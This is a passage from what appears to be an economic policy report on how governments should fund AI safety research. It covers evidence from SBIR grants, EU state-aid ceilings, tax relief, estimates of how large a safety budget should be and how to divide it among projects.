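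Congress has nevertheless allowed much larger awards. The 2026 law, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), lets big agencies give up to $30 million to a firm that has already had a Phase II award. The firm must match the award with new money from investors or other government programmes. An agency may spend up to 0.5% of its outside research budget on these awards, which is nearly a sixth of what it must reserve for SBIR.

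The matching rule keeps out firms that nobody else will back, which reduces adverse selection, but it also favours the firms that least need help. The law counts only matching money that results from the award, but officials will find it hard to tell whether investors would have come anyway. Safety research like project A would struggle to attract private matching money, so another public programme would have to supply it.

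### Open calls or specified topics

In what GAO calls a conventional topic, the agency defines the problem, such as the need for a safer battery for a particular missile. In an open topic, the agency names a broad area, and firms propose both the need and the solution. Agencies split the $4.4 billion almost equally between the two.

The Air Force began running both kinds of competition side by side in 2018. *Opening up Military Innovation* (2021), by Howell, Jason Rathje, John Van Reenen and Jun Wong, used evaluators' scores to compare firms that narrowly won each kind with firms that narrowly lost. Winning an open competition made a firm more likely to raise venture capital, obtain patents and win later defence contracts outside SBIR. The researchers treated those contracts as a sign that the military was adopting the technology. Conventional awards brought no such gains but made a firm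 more likely to win further SBIR awards.

Open calls also attracted younger firms with less experience of defence work, which could explain some of the difference. But conventional topics did better when the Air Force worded them less specifically. This suggests that the freedom itself helps, because a firm often knows better than an official what its technology could do.

Critics have long complained that SBIR gives repeated awards to the same firms. SBA's *Updated Minimum Performance Standards for Commercialization* (2026) sets out a stricter rule, under which firms with more than 25 Phase II awards in five years would have to earn at least 33% of their revenue, and later 50%, outside SBIR's first two phases. Firms that fell short would lose access to new Phase I awards for a year. Cohen et al. defend frequent winners, at least in military work, where experience of military needs is valuable.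 They note that SBIR firms ultimately attract more than $4 of other defence funding for each dollar of SBIR money. That ratio doesn't measure the effect of the awards, because it doesn't account for what similar firms would have attracted without them.

The agencies' records are too incomplete to compare open topics with conventional ones. GAO found that firms had submitted the required sales and investment data for less than half of their earlier awards.

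A safety fund could reasonably conclude that it should describe problems broadly and let applicants suggest solutions, but the Air Force's open awards also put every firm through an early test of demand. The Air Force was itself a possible buyer, and to move on to Phase II, a firm had to find a part of the Air Force that wanted to try its product.

A safety product may have no buyer if it mainly protects people other than the customer, so under an open call, a firm that wants to survive will propose something it can sell, like project C. Venture capitalists will prefer that too. The fund would then look successful by the measure used in the energy and Air Force studies while paying for work that needs no subsidy.

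Where demand is missing, the funder should specify the result it wants, such as detecting aims planted in a model, and leave the method open. A public testing body could agree in advance to try any method that achieves it.

### Does public money replace private money?

Scott Wallsten reached a much bleaker conclusion about SBIR in *The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D* (2000). He compared 367 firms that won awards in 1990–92 with 90 unsuccessful applicants. Firms that already do a lot of research tend to win more awards, so he used differences in the funding available for each firm's field to separate the effect of an award from the firm's existing strength. Each dollar of SBIR money appeared to reduce a firm's own research spending by about a dollar, and the awards had no measurable effect on employment. If that were true everywhere, additionality would be about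 zero and the programme would fail the funding test.

However, Wallsten's result on spending comes from a small group of publicly traded firms, which could raise money on the stock market. Howell, by contrast, found the largest effects among firms that were short of cash. Both studies may be right about the firms they examined. If so, crowding out depends heavily on who receives the grant, and a grant to a large AI developer looks much more like the grants Wallsten studied than those Howell studied.

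Public research can also affect companies that receive no grant. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues studied this in *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (2019), using grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. The NIH divides its budget among institutes, most of which cover particular diseases or organs, but panels organised by scientific field score the proposals. One proposal can therefore be funded while an equally good one is rejected, because its institute has more money or fewer strong applicants. The researchers used these chance differences to compare areas that received more money than expected with areas that received less. They then traced company patents back to the research behind them.

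An extra $10 million of NIH funding led to between two and three additional patents by drug and biotechnology companies. About half of the resulting patents were for diseases other than the one the money was meant for. Nelson described this kind of unpredictable benefit in 1959, and a funder who pays only for a stated application would miss much of it.

*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (2019), by Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen, covers industries in rich countries and individual firms in France. Governments mostly change defence research budgets for military and political reasons, and the changes affect aerospace far more than textiles. This let the researchers separate the effect of public money from governments' tendency to fund industries that are already growing. When publicly funded research in an industry rose by 10%, privately funded research rose by about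 4.3%.

Economists call this crowding in, and they usually welcome it. In AI it could be harmful if the extra private money went into making models more capable. A safety fund's managers would therefore need to know what that money pays for, as well as how much there is.

### When the money goes into pay

Research budgets mostly pay for people, and new scientists take years to train. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), Austan Goolsbee argued that much of an increase in public research spending therefore goes to higher pay for existing scientists. He found that American scientists' pay rose with federal research spending, especially in occupations that defence projects needed, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He calculated that estimates ignoring this effect could overstate what research spending achieves by 30 to 50%. Higher pay also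 raises costs for companies without grants, which may then do less research.

A simple calculation shows why the supply of researchers matters so much. Assume that all of a field's spending goes on researchers, and that a 1% rise in pay attracts e% more of them. For a small increase in spending, the share that buys additional research is then

e / (1 + e)

and the rest goes into higher pay.

| Extra researchers when pay rises by 1% | Share of new money that buys research | Share that goes into higher pay |
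|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 20% | 80% |
| 1% | 50% | 50% |
| 3% | 75% | 25% |

In the first case, a government must spend about 50 to get 10 worth of additional research. Moretti and his co-authors found, somewhat reassuringly, that the extra private research involved more research jobs and not only higher pay. But people who can do good alignment research are much scarcer than engineers in general, and AI companies compete for them.

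A single fund the size of the Alignment Project probably has little effect on safety researchers' pay, because AI companies largely set it. The larger risk is that the fund supports people who would have worked on safety anyway. If a grant moves a researcher from one university safety group to another, the public gains almost nothing. Safety gains a researcher if the grant brings in a mathematician from another field. If it attracts someone who would otherwise have made models more capable, the public may benefit from both the added safety work and the lost capabilities work. Doctoral places and training for people from other fields directly increase the number of safety researchers, so they are a good use of money when a shortage of researchers is what limits the field, although they take years to have an effect.

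A small fund can't noticeably raise the price of compute, but a $305,000 grant must also cover salaries and won't pay for many experiments with large models. It also can't buy access to the newest models if the developer refuses.

### What carries over to AI safety

Howell's finding on first-phase grants is the most useful one for a safety fund. It suggests giving many small grants for early trials to young firms that are short of cash, and being more sceptical of large later grants. This approach suits start-ups that build testing and monitoring tools, including the specialised British assurance companies, but not OpenAI or Google, which are far too big for SBIR and can easily pay for a prototype.

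AI also changes faster than energy technology. A firm typically spends six months to a year on Phase I and about two years on Phase II, with a wait before each award. By the end, a tool designed for one generation of models may have to work on quite different ones. The recent lapse lengthened these waits. *Recap* (2026), from the American law firm Duane Morris, reported that companies seeking NIH grants went roughly nine months without a way to apply, and that award dates now stretch well into 2027. Such delays would harm basic research like project A less than a testing tool like project B.

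The measures of success are harder to apply to safety research. Patents are a fair record of progress in drugs or batteries, but safety researchers often publish a method so that anyone can use it. A test that leads a company to delay a dangerous model produces no patent and reduces the company's revenue, so it would look like a failure by the usual measures. Cohen et al. warn against judging even SBIR by a single outcome, because sales figures leave out defence technology that reaches the military through another contractor. A safety fund could instead look at whether outsiders use a method, as DARPA could for AI Forge.

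Comparing applicants who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost would still work if funds keep their scores. Two years after awarding grants, the UK AI Security Institute could ask the Alignment Project applicants who narrowly missed out whether they had done the research anyway. If four out of 20 had, roughly 80% of the projects funded near the cutoff would not have happened without the grants. The institute would also have to ask who funded those four, since a charity that supported one of them may have turned away somebody else.

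Sixty grants are too few to detect a change like the one Howell found in venture capital. Reliably distinguishing a 19% rate from a 10% rate takes more than 200 teams on each side of the funding cutoff. Several funds would have to pool their records, which would be much easier if they agreed now on what to record.

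## European rules on the public share of a company's research costs

SBIR usually pays the whole cost of a small firm's project, whatever the firm hopes to earn from it. EU law, by contrast, limits the percentage of a company's research costs that member governments may pay. It calls this percentage the aid intensity, and the limit falls as the research gets closer to a product. These rules weren't written for AI safety research, but they apply to it as they do to other research.

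### Why the Union restricts aid

The EU's treaties generally forbid governments from favouring particular companies with public money if this distorts competition and affects trade between member countries. Without such a rule, a company could take customers from a better rival because its government was richer, and other governments might respond with their own subsidies. A grant to a university for independent research usually falls outside the rule because the university isn't selling anything.

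The treaties allow exceptions, and the European Commission, which polices them, has published guidelines for research aid. A government must identify a market failure, such as knowledge spillovers, that the aid would correct. The aid must have an incentive effect, meaning that it leads the company to do something it otherwise would not. It must also be no larger than necessary. For very large grants, the Commission compares the company's plans and expected profits with and without the aid, which comes close to calculating the minimum subsidy.

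According to the European Commission's *Review of the General Block Exemption Regulation*, governments must normally notify the Commission of planned aid and wait for approval, but the regulation exempts certain kinds of aid from both steps. Going through them for every grant would be slow. In 2024, governments reported 6,509 measures under the regulation, or 69% of all active aid measures, compared with 41% in 2014. A research grant qualifies if it stays below a size limit (€35 million per company and project for mainly industrial research) and within the ceilings on the public share of research costs.

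The regulation's check for an incentive effect is much weaker than the principle behind it. A company must apply in writing before work starts. A large company that gets a one-off grant outside any general scheme must also show that the aid makes the project bigger or faster, or increases total spending on it. Lexxion's *The Draft New GBER*, a commentary by a lawyer-economist, describes very similar tests in the regulation's planned replacement. The developer of project C could decide on the project in March, apply to a general scheme in April, start in May and still pass. The check prevents grants for work already under way, but an official learns little from it about what the company would have done without the money.

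### The ceilings

The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 651/2014* (2014), last amended in 2023, sets a basic ceiling for each kind of research.

- Fundamental research seeks new knowledge with no direct commercial use in view. The state may pay up to 100% of the eligible costs.
- Industrial research seeks new knowledge or skills for developing a product, process or service, or for improving one significantly. The ceiling is 50%.
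- Experimental development uses existing knowledge to make something new or better. It includes prototypes, pilots and testing in realistic conditions, and the ceiling is 25%.

The last two ceilings rise by 10 percentage points for a medium-sized firm and 20 for a small one. They rise by another 15 if the company publishes its results widely, releases them as free software, or offers licences to everyone at a market price. Certain kinds of collaboration, such as with a university or a smaller firm, also add 15 points, but a company that both collaborates and publishes gets them only once. Projects in poorer regions and some projects that several countries design together qualify for separate increases. The total can't exceed 80%.

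National governments build their schemes within these limits. In Luxembourg, a large firm can receive at most 25% of its development costs, while a small firm that collaborates can receive 60%, according to Guichet.lu's *Financial aid for research and development (R&D) projects*. Eligible costs include staff, equipment, outside research and overheads. Norway follows the same rules as a member of the European Economic Area, and the text on its Research Council's website allows firms to claim overheads at a flat rate of up to 20% of their other costs.

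### A €10 million interpretability project

Suppose a company wants to study how language models represent their aims, which is fundamental research and costs €2 million. It then plans to spend €5 million of industrial research on turning the findings into a method for detecting deception, and €3 million on developing a monitoring tool. If the company is large and keeps the results to itself, the most the state can pay, in millions of euros, is

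(100% × 2) + (50% × 5) + (25% × 3) = 5.25

| Size of company | Ceiling if it keeps the results private | Ceiling if it publishes them widely |
|---|---|---|
| Large | €5.25 million | €6.45 million |
| Medium | €6.05 million | €7.25 million |
| Small | €6.85 million | €7.80 million |

Publication adds €1.2 million to the large company's maximum public funding but only €950,000 to the small company's, because the public share of the small company's industrial research costs is capped at 80% and would otherwise reach 85%.

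A government may offer less than these maximums. At the basic ceiling, the large company must contribute €4.75 million, so it will go ahead only if it expects a private return of at least that much. If it expects to earn €7 million, a €3 million grant would be enough, and paying the full €5.25 million would waste €2.25 million.

The addition for publication is one of the best parts of the formula, because it offers more money for research that more people can use. But it won't persuade a company that expects to lose more than €1.2 million when rivals copy its tool. It's also a poor fit for some safety research. A company that discovers how to get a model to help with biological weapons shouldn't publish the details, although it could still qualify by collaborating with a university on the right terms.

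The addition for small firms makes sense if they find it hard to raise money, and Howell's energy study supports this. But the EU defines a small firm as one with fewer than 50 staff and either sales or assets of no more than €10 million. An AI start-up with 40 employees, no sales and a billion euros from investors could therefore count as small.

### The replacement due in 2027

The regulation expires at the end of 2026. The Commission published a draft replacement in February and planned to adopt it by the end of the year, to take effect on 1 January 2027. In late October The Guild's *Universities call for smarter State aid rules to strengthen Europe’s innovation capacity* (2026) still called for changes, including more help for companies that grow out of university research. A month later Legal 500's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) listed the new regulation as expected in early 2027. The ceilings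 in the example were therefore still current. Existing schemes can continue for six months after the old regulation expires, but grants under new schemes may follow different rules.

The draft adds a category of "applied research", which combines industrial research and experimental development. As Lexxion notes, governments would no longer have to distinguish between the two. That would help in AI, where a team may discover something about a model and build a tool from it in the same week. It would also remove the incentive to label development as industrial research, which currently raises a large company's ceiling by €250,000 for every €1 million of costs moved. The company would still gain by describing applied work as fundamental. In the example, €8 million would fall into the new category, and a single ceiling of about 41% would leave the maximum total aid unchanged.

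The draft would also allow higher percentages for small amounts of research aid and drop the duty to evaluate large schemes afterwards. The first change is reasonable because it costs little and saves paperwork. The second looks like a mistake, because if officials barely check whether a grant will change anything before awarding it, a good evaluation is their main chance to find out.

### Is closeness to market a good guide?

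The ceilings are based on the premise that a company earns more from research that is closer to a product. Nelson's account of basic research gives a good reason to expect this. Howell's finding that early grants had a larger effect than later ones is also consistent with it, though the firms she studied were small and worked on energy.

The premise works tolerably well for the three invented projects, which each cost 10. But it is easy to invent more safety projects for which it fails badly. The last two rows of the table show two of these, with assumed private returns of 1 and 14. The classification is a rough judgement, and the ceilings apply to a large company that doesn't publish or collaborate.

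| Project | Likely category | Ceiling | Minimum subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: how AI systems come to pursue unintended goals | Fundamental research | 10 | 9 |
| B: a testing tool that rivals will copy | Industrial research | 5 | 3 |
| C: repairing a customer-service chatbot | Experimental development | 2.5 | 0 |
| Trying out a new test of whether a nearly finished model could help to make biological weapons | Experimental development | 2.5 | 9 |
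| How training shapes a model's aims, with results that also make training cheaper | Fundamental research | 10 | 0 |

The weapons test is as close to market as research can be, because the company is about to release the model. But the test mostly protects people who will never buy from the company, and it may reduce sales by delaying the release. The state could pay only 2.5 of the 9 needed, or 6 if the company were small and published its results. A rule that makes companies pay a large share will tend to eliminate the projects that help them least.

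The training study has the opposite problem. A government may pay for all of it, even though the developer would have paid for it anyway. The legal definition of fundamental research offers some protection because it excludes work with a direct commercial use in view. But a developer can truthfully say that it is only trying to understand how training works and still expect to save a great deal of money if it succeeds. The largest AI developers already employ interpretability researchers at their own expense, which should make an official suspicious of a request to pay their salaries in full.

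Defenders of the ceilings can answer that a crude rule is hard to manipulate. A company that could get 90% for late-stage testing by claiming to protect outsiders would make that claim about every product test. A government that badly wants the weapons test can also buy it at a market price, which isn't aid, or pay a public laboratory to run it. Or it can require companies to run the test. The EU's AI Act already obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. This kind of duty makes companies pay for known tests, but it gives no single company much reason to invent a better one for everybody.

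EU law also has a better way to account for benefits to outsiders, in its rules on pollution. These have generally counted only the extra investment that makes a factory cleaner than it would otherwise have been. Lexxion reports that the draft would let governments apply the percentages to the whole investment, set the amount by competition, or in some cases use the "funding gap", essentially a project's cost minus what it will earn. A funding-gap option for late-stage safety testing would allow a grant of 9 for the weapons test and nothing for an ordinary product trial. Officials would have to examine the company's figures, so the option would be worthwhile only for expensive projects.

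### British and American rules

Britain replaced the EU's rules with the Subsidy Control Act 2022. A public authority that wants to subsidise a company must now judge the plan against seven principles. The subsidy must serve a specific public aim, such as correcting a market failure, and be proportionate to it. It must change what the company does and shouldn't normally pay for anything the company would have funded anyway. The authority must also consider whether some other measure would work better and whether the benefits outweigh the harm to competition and trade.

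The Act sets no general percentage. A British official could therefore pay 9 for the weapons test and refuse to pay for the training study, as long as the evidence supported both decisions. But the applicant holds most of that evidence. The authority giving the subsidy also normally approves it. A rival can challenge the subsidy before the Competition Appeal Tribunal, but must act quickly and probably knows little about the project. Officials understandably fall back on simple percentages, as DSIT did when it set a normal limit of one half for its Sovereign AI grants.

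The American rule for energy research looks more like the EU's. Section 988 of the Energy Policy Act of 2005 requires sources other than the federal government to pay at least 20% of the cost of research and development, and at least half the cost of demonstrating a technology or applying it commercially. The Energy Department can exempt basic research and can lower either share in some circumstances. The law doesn't cover AI safety, but applying it to the interpretability project shows how much more generous it is. If the €3 million for the monitoring tool counted as demonstration, the public could pay

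(100% × 2) + (80% × 5) + (50% × 3) = 7.5

or €7.5 million, without any requirement that the firm be small or publish its results. The company may contribute staff time and equipment instead of cash. That makes it easier to take part, but it also makes the contribution weaker evidence of what the project is worth to the company, since it might have employed the same people anyway.

### Relief for whatever the company chooses

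Most rich countries also support research through the tax system. The company, rather than an official, decides what to study, and it claims a fixed share of its qualifying costs. Since 2024 most British companies have been able to claim a credit of 20%. The credit is taxable, so a company paying the main 25% rate of corporation tax keeps about 15%, or 1.5 on a project costing 10.

A tax credit of 1.5 is too little for project A, which needs 9, or project B, which needs 3. Project C's developer receives the credit for work it would have done anyway. The credit changes a company's decision only when the project would otherwise lose less than 1.5. There may be many such projects, and the great attraction of tax relief is that the state doesn't have to identify them. But few of them will be safety projects whose benefits go mainly to outsiders.

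The best evidence that tax relief can nevertheless increase research comes from Britain. In *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?* (2023), Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues studied a 2008 change that raised the asset limit for a more generous relief, meant for small and medium-sized firms, from €43 million to €86 million. Like Howell, they compared firms on either side of the new limit, using assets from 2007 so that no firm could have lowered its reported assets to qualify. Firms just below the limit roughly doubled their research spending and obtained about 60% more patents. Other firms working on similar technologies also patented more.

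A company can inflate its research spending by relabelling ordinary costs, but it can't produce patents that way. The rise in patents therefore makes the study strong evidence of additionality for middle-sized firms, many of which were probably short of cash. The evidence is much weaker for an AI developer with billions to spend. The draft EU regulation, however, would treat any tax relief that companies receive automatically on objective criteria as having an incentive effect, whoever claims it.

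Some governments are cutting back. The OECD's *Restoring Public Finances* lists reductions in research tax relief among the savings that governments reported.

Tax relief's main drawback for a safety funder is that it subsidises capability research at the same rate as safety research. Gan's model starts with ten units of capability research for every unit of safety research, so relief that increased all research by the same percentage would add to them in the same ratio. A higher rate for safety research alone would improve that ratio, but it would also reward developers for labelling more of their work as safety, and tax inspectors would have to judge those claims. Limiting the higher rate to research whose results are published would at least let outside researchers check the claims.

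## How large a safety research budget should be and how to divide it

A grant fund needs a fixed total, unlike tax relief, where the state refunds a share of whatever companies decide to spend. Whoever sets that total has to turn away some projects that would have done good.

### What governments spend now

The most detailed figures are American, and even those are incomplete. *Innovation Lightbulb*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts federal spending on non-defence AI research at roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal year 2025. A national commission had called for $16 billion by that year. Private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. All three figures cover AI in general, and safety accounts for only part of each.

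The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* estimated the safety share of the NSF's AI grants, which the NSF had not published. It searched the grants of the NSF's computing directorate for 2018 to 2022, drew 100 at random for each year, and sorted them by reading their titles and abstracts. About 10–15% of the AI money went to what it called trustworthy AI. Robustness received about 6%, and interpretability and fairness about 2% each. Privacy rose from under 1% to over 6%. Including projects with only a partial interest in these topics raised the total to about 18%.

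Robustness and interpretability together make up about 8% and come closest to safety research in the usual sense. If the same share applied to the whole $3.3 billion, federal safety research would cost about $260 million a year. That is a guess, since other agencies may have different priorities.

| Spending | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| US federal AI research outside defence | $3.3 billion in 2025 | All AI topics |
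| NSF's AI research | Nearly $800 million a year | All AI topics |
| NSF programmes specifically for trustworthy AI | About $20 million a year | Safety, fairness and related topics |
| CAISSI, the American testing centre | $10 million a year | Testing and standards |
| UK AI Security Institute | About $80 million a year | Testing, research and grants |
| Alignment Project | £27 million in total | Grants for alignment research |

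The figure for CAISSI comes from the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026), which says that the centre's British counterpart has about eight times as much funding. Money wasn't the American centre's only problem, since it also lacked a permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

Companies reveal less about their spending. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic said what its 2026 safety measures cost, and the roughly $10 million from Schmidt Sciences is only one charity's contribution, so nobody can calculate a reliable total.

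### Why a small share is weak evidence of a shortage

Campaigners for more safety funding often cite the small share of AI papers or grants that deals with safety. The *Trust Issues* estimate shows how loosely such figures define safety. A project to make image recognition work in unfamiliar conditions counts as robustness, although anyone who sells image recognition wants the same thing. The samples are also small. If 60 of a year's 100 grants concerned AI, a 12% share would be about seven grants, and chance could easily make it three or twelve. The study also stops in 2022, before most of the recent growth in AI.

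The number of papers published is a poor measure of how much safety research is being done. Anthropic's work on securing its servers produced few papers, if any, while a university can publish several from one small grant. A count also gives the same weight to a week's survey and to an experiment that used a million dollars' worth of computing. Companies choose what to publish, so a fall in their safety papers could reflect more secrecy rather than less research.

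Safety research is underfunded if the next project would bring society more than it costs and nobody will pay for it. Even an accurate figure for safety's share wouldn't show this. Brakes account for a small part of a car's price, but that doesn't mean cars need more of them. The Alignment Project left 41 shortlisted proposals unfunded, which is better evidence of a shortage than any percentage, though some of the proposals may have been weak.

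The difficulty isn't unique to AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Research Agenda* says that American science policy still lacks answers to basic questions about what research spending produces, for whom, and how soon.

### What a $10 billion programme would have to achieve

Even if the benefits of safety research are unknown, we can ask how large they would have to be to justify the spending. RAND's *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security* (March 2026) does this for a $10 billion American programme. It uses break-even analysis across a range of plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs, according to the summary in Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid* (2026), a discussion page about the study.

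In its simplest form, a break-even analysis of a programme to prevent a disaster needs one division:

required fall in probability = cost of the programme / loss if the disaster happens

The following figures illustrate the method and are not RAND's. If the disaster would cost the United States $1 trillion, a $10 billion programme breaks even by making it one percentage point less likely. The programme would have to reduce the probability by ten points if the loss were $100 billion, and by a tenth of a point if it were $10 trillion. If raising the money costs the economy another 30% of the programme's budget, each reduction must be 30% larger.

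The same calculation can include the commercial benefits of a mixed-aim programme. American GDP is about $29 trillion a year. If the programme led hospitals and businesses to adopt useful AI sooner, and this raised GDP by about 0.035% for a single year, the programme would have paid for itself even if it prevented no disasters.

Break-even analysis is most useful when people disagree about a risk, because it shows how much of the risk the programme must remove to justify its cost under each person's estimate. Someone who puts the chance of a trillion-dollar accident at 0.5% can't support the programme on that ground alone, because even removing the whole risk would be worth only half the cost. For someone who puts it at 20%, the programme breaks even if it removes a twentieth of the risk.

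But the method makes it easy to approve too much spending. Suppose the first $2 billion would lower the probability of the trillion-dollar disaster by 0.8 percentage points, and the full $10 billion would lower it by 1.1. The whole programme passes the test, with benefits of $11 billion, but its last $8 billion adds only $3 billion in benefits. A government should therefore apply the test to each addition to the budget. It should also count only results that would not have happened without the money. If companies would have produced half of the results anyway, the programme has to achieve twice as much in total to break even.

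Some proposals include a sum but little argument for that amount. The New Lines Institute (2026), another American think tank, wants $1.5 billion over five years for "neuro-symbolic" systems, which combine machine learning with explicit logical rules, in uses where failure could kill people. That is $300 million a year for one technical approach, whereas the evidence from American small-business grants favours describing the problem broadly and letting applicants choose the approach.

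### A share of national income

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, tried to calculate the best amount directly. He treats AI as a one-time risk of death for everybody and values each life at about $10 million, the figure American agencies use in decisions about road safety or pollution. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). For comparison, he notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which posed a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

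How much to spend depends on what the money achieves. Jones's assumption about this can be written as

remaining risk = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^X]

where X is the total spending, measured in years of GDP. The symbol δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that spending could ever remove, and ξ is the fraction of that removable share that would disappear if the country spent one whole year's GDP. In the main case δ₀ is 1%, φ and ξ are both one half, the danger comes after ten years, and the welfare of future generations counts for nothing.

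The best policy is to keep spending on safety until another dollar would be worth more as consumption. In Jones's main case, that means spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. With half the initial risk, the best level is 8.3%. He also ran ten million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs. It was zero in a third of them, mostly because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. One per cent of American GDP is about $290 billion a year, nearly ninety times what the federal government spends on all AI research outside defence.

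However, the main result fails a simple check. Spending a year's GDP costs $85,000 per person. Under Jones's assumptions, it removes half of the removable risk, or a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 at $10 million per life. A selfish person would refuse, and since the first dollars achieve the most, would also refuse any smaller amount at the same rate. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person for a benefit of about $33,000. The March 2025 draft appears to count the safety benefit of ten years of spending but only one year of lost consumption.

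With that corrected and everything else unchanged, the best amount in the main case is zero, but it is extremely sensitive to the size of the risk. Spending becomes worthwhile once the initial risk exceeds about 2.4%, and at 5% the best amount is about 8% of GDP a year. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, though that risk needn't arrive within ten years. If the government also counts one later generation as large as the present one, with each life worth twice that of a 40-year-old today, even a 1% risk justifies spending about 5% of GDP.

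So the draft's claim that selfish people should usually want to spend at least 1% of GDP is much weaker than it looks. The claim still appears in the abstract of Jones's published chapter. He was more cautious in an article for Stanford's business school, telling Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was. Platypus Economics' *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?*, by an economist friend of his, discloses that Jones is now on leave at Anthropic, although he wrote the paper before he went there.

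A much smaller programme could still be an excellent investment. Jones's curve implies that the first $10 billion would remove about one part in 4,000 of the removable risk. If each American life is valued at $10 million, the programme would need to remove one part in 1,700 to pay for itself. But no evidence supports the curve at this scale, and early spending could easily remove several times more risk than it implies, because some questions about AI safety have hardly been studied and a government can start with those that are cheapest to study.

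However, the curve probably overstates what the largest budgets would achieve. If a country spent a year's GDP on safety research, much of the money would go into higher pay rather than more research. The spending Jones considers also needn't be on research. The 4% lost during Covid-19 was mostly economic activity that people gave up, and the closest equivalent for AI would be slower deployment. A figure for how much a country should sacrifice to reduce a risk is therefore a poor guide to the size of a grant programme.

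In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, with no special weight on the distant future, already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. That conclusion requires only that a few good projects remain unfunded, and it doesn't depend on a particular share of national income.

### Dividing the money among the three projects

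A budget can also be built from the bottom, by ranking projects and funding them in order. For the three invented projects, the useful ranking is by net social gain per unit of public money:

a(S − C) / s

As before, a is the chance that the project would not happen without public money, S is its social benefit, C is its cost and s is the public payment. An official can't observe private returns, so even project C, the chatbot repair, might need public money. Suppose the official estimates a at 0.95 for project A, 0.6 for project B and 0.1 for project C. Projects A and B receive their minimum subsidies. Project C receives a quarter of its cost, which is the basic European ceiling for work that close to a product. All these numbers are invented.

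| Project | Chance it would not happen unaided | Public payment | Net gain per unit of public money | Net gain per unit if the state pays all 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: study of unintended goals | 0.95 | 9 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| B: testing tool | 0.6 | 3 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| C: chatbot repair | 0.1 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 |

The gains exclude the cost of raising taxes. Project B comes first by a wide margin because its developer pays most of the bill. If the state pays the full cost of every project, A ranks above B. A fund that always pays in full, as the Alignment Project does for universities, should therefore prefer basic work, while a fund that can share costs with companies should actively seek projects like B. An official who can't tell exactly how much B needs should offer too much rather than too little, because paying 4 instead of 3 still yields a gain of 3 per unit, whereas offering 2 may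 yield nothing.

Project C passes the funding test when λ is 0.3, because its expected gain of 2.5 is well above the cost of raising 2.5 in tax. But the budget is limited, and funding C would take money from better projects like A and B, so those should be funded first.

A capability spillover could change the ranking of A and B. If B's testing tool also helped developers build more dangerous systems, that harm would be subtracted from B's net benefit of 20. At the lower payments, B falls behind A once the harm exceeds about 12. Nobody can measure such a harm exactly, but an official might be able to judge whether it is closer to 2 or to 15.

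The ranking doesn't mean that B should get the whole budget, because the tenth testing tool will find fewer new faults than the first. Suppose the budget is 36 and each further project of the same kind brings a fifth less net gain than the one before it.

| How the fund spends 36 | Total expected net gain |
|---|---|
| Four projects like A | 42 |
| Twelve projects like B | 56 |
| Two like A and six like B | 70 |

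The best division of the budget is the one where the last unit of money spent in each field achieves about the same. Here, that means giving half the money to work like A, even though the first B achieved two and a half times as much for the same money as the first A.

The same list can set the size of the budget. If other public programmes bring a net gain of 1 per unit spent, the fund should stop when its next project would bring no more than that. By then it will have supported seven projects like B and three like A, at a total cost of 48. If the money has no better use and only the cost of taxation matters (0.3 per unit), the fund should grow to 123 and also support six projects like C. Most of the disagreement about the right budget may be about what else the money could do.

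Some evidence from outside AI favours the more basic research on the list. Sytsma and Scott (2026) found in *The Composition of Federal R&D Spending and U.S. Productivity Growth*, a RAND working paper, that increases in basic research brought the largest gains in American productivity. But productivity figures barely reflect the value of preventing accidents, so the finding supports basic research in general more strongly than it supports any particular share of a safety fund.

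### How a fund with two goals drifts

Even the division that is best in theory may not last if ministers tell a fund both to make AI safer and to help the industry grow, and then review it every year. Reviewers can easily count sales, jobs and private investment, but not the accidents that a better theory of AI goals will prevent.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) that when someone has two tasks, rewarding the one that is easy to measure can draw effort away from the other. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may neglect students' curiosity and writing. Stronger rewards make the neglect worse, so it can be better to pay a flat salary than to reward only the measurable task.

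A manager with a budget of 36 who cares about next year's sales figures will choose projects like C. Fourteen of them would cost 35 and bring an expected net gain of only about 12, compared with 70 for the best division of the budget. The annual report would still look good, because most of the repaired chatbots would sell. The manager need not be dishonest, and may sincerely believe that successful products are the best sign of good safety work.

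Something like this could easily happen to the British assurance fund or to AI Forge. Better measures of safety would help a little. But some good basic research won't have produced anything usable by the time of the review, and a manager who knows this will avoid such research.

Holmström and Milgrom's other remedy is to give the two kinds of task to different people. This fits an older rule from the economist Jan Tinbergen's *On the Theory of Economic Policy* (1952), that a government needs at least as many policy instruments as it has independent targets. If one fund with a fixed budget serves both growth and safety, ministers may be able to get more growth only by accepting less safety. With separate funds, they can judge the growth fund by sales and private investment, and the safety fund by what it adds for people outside the companies.

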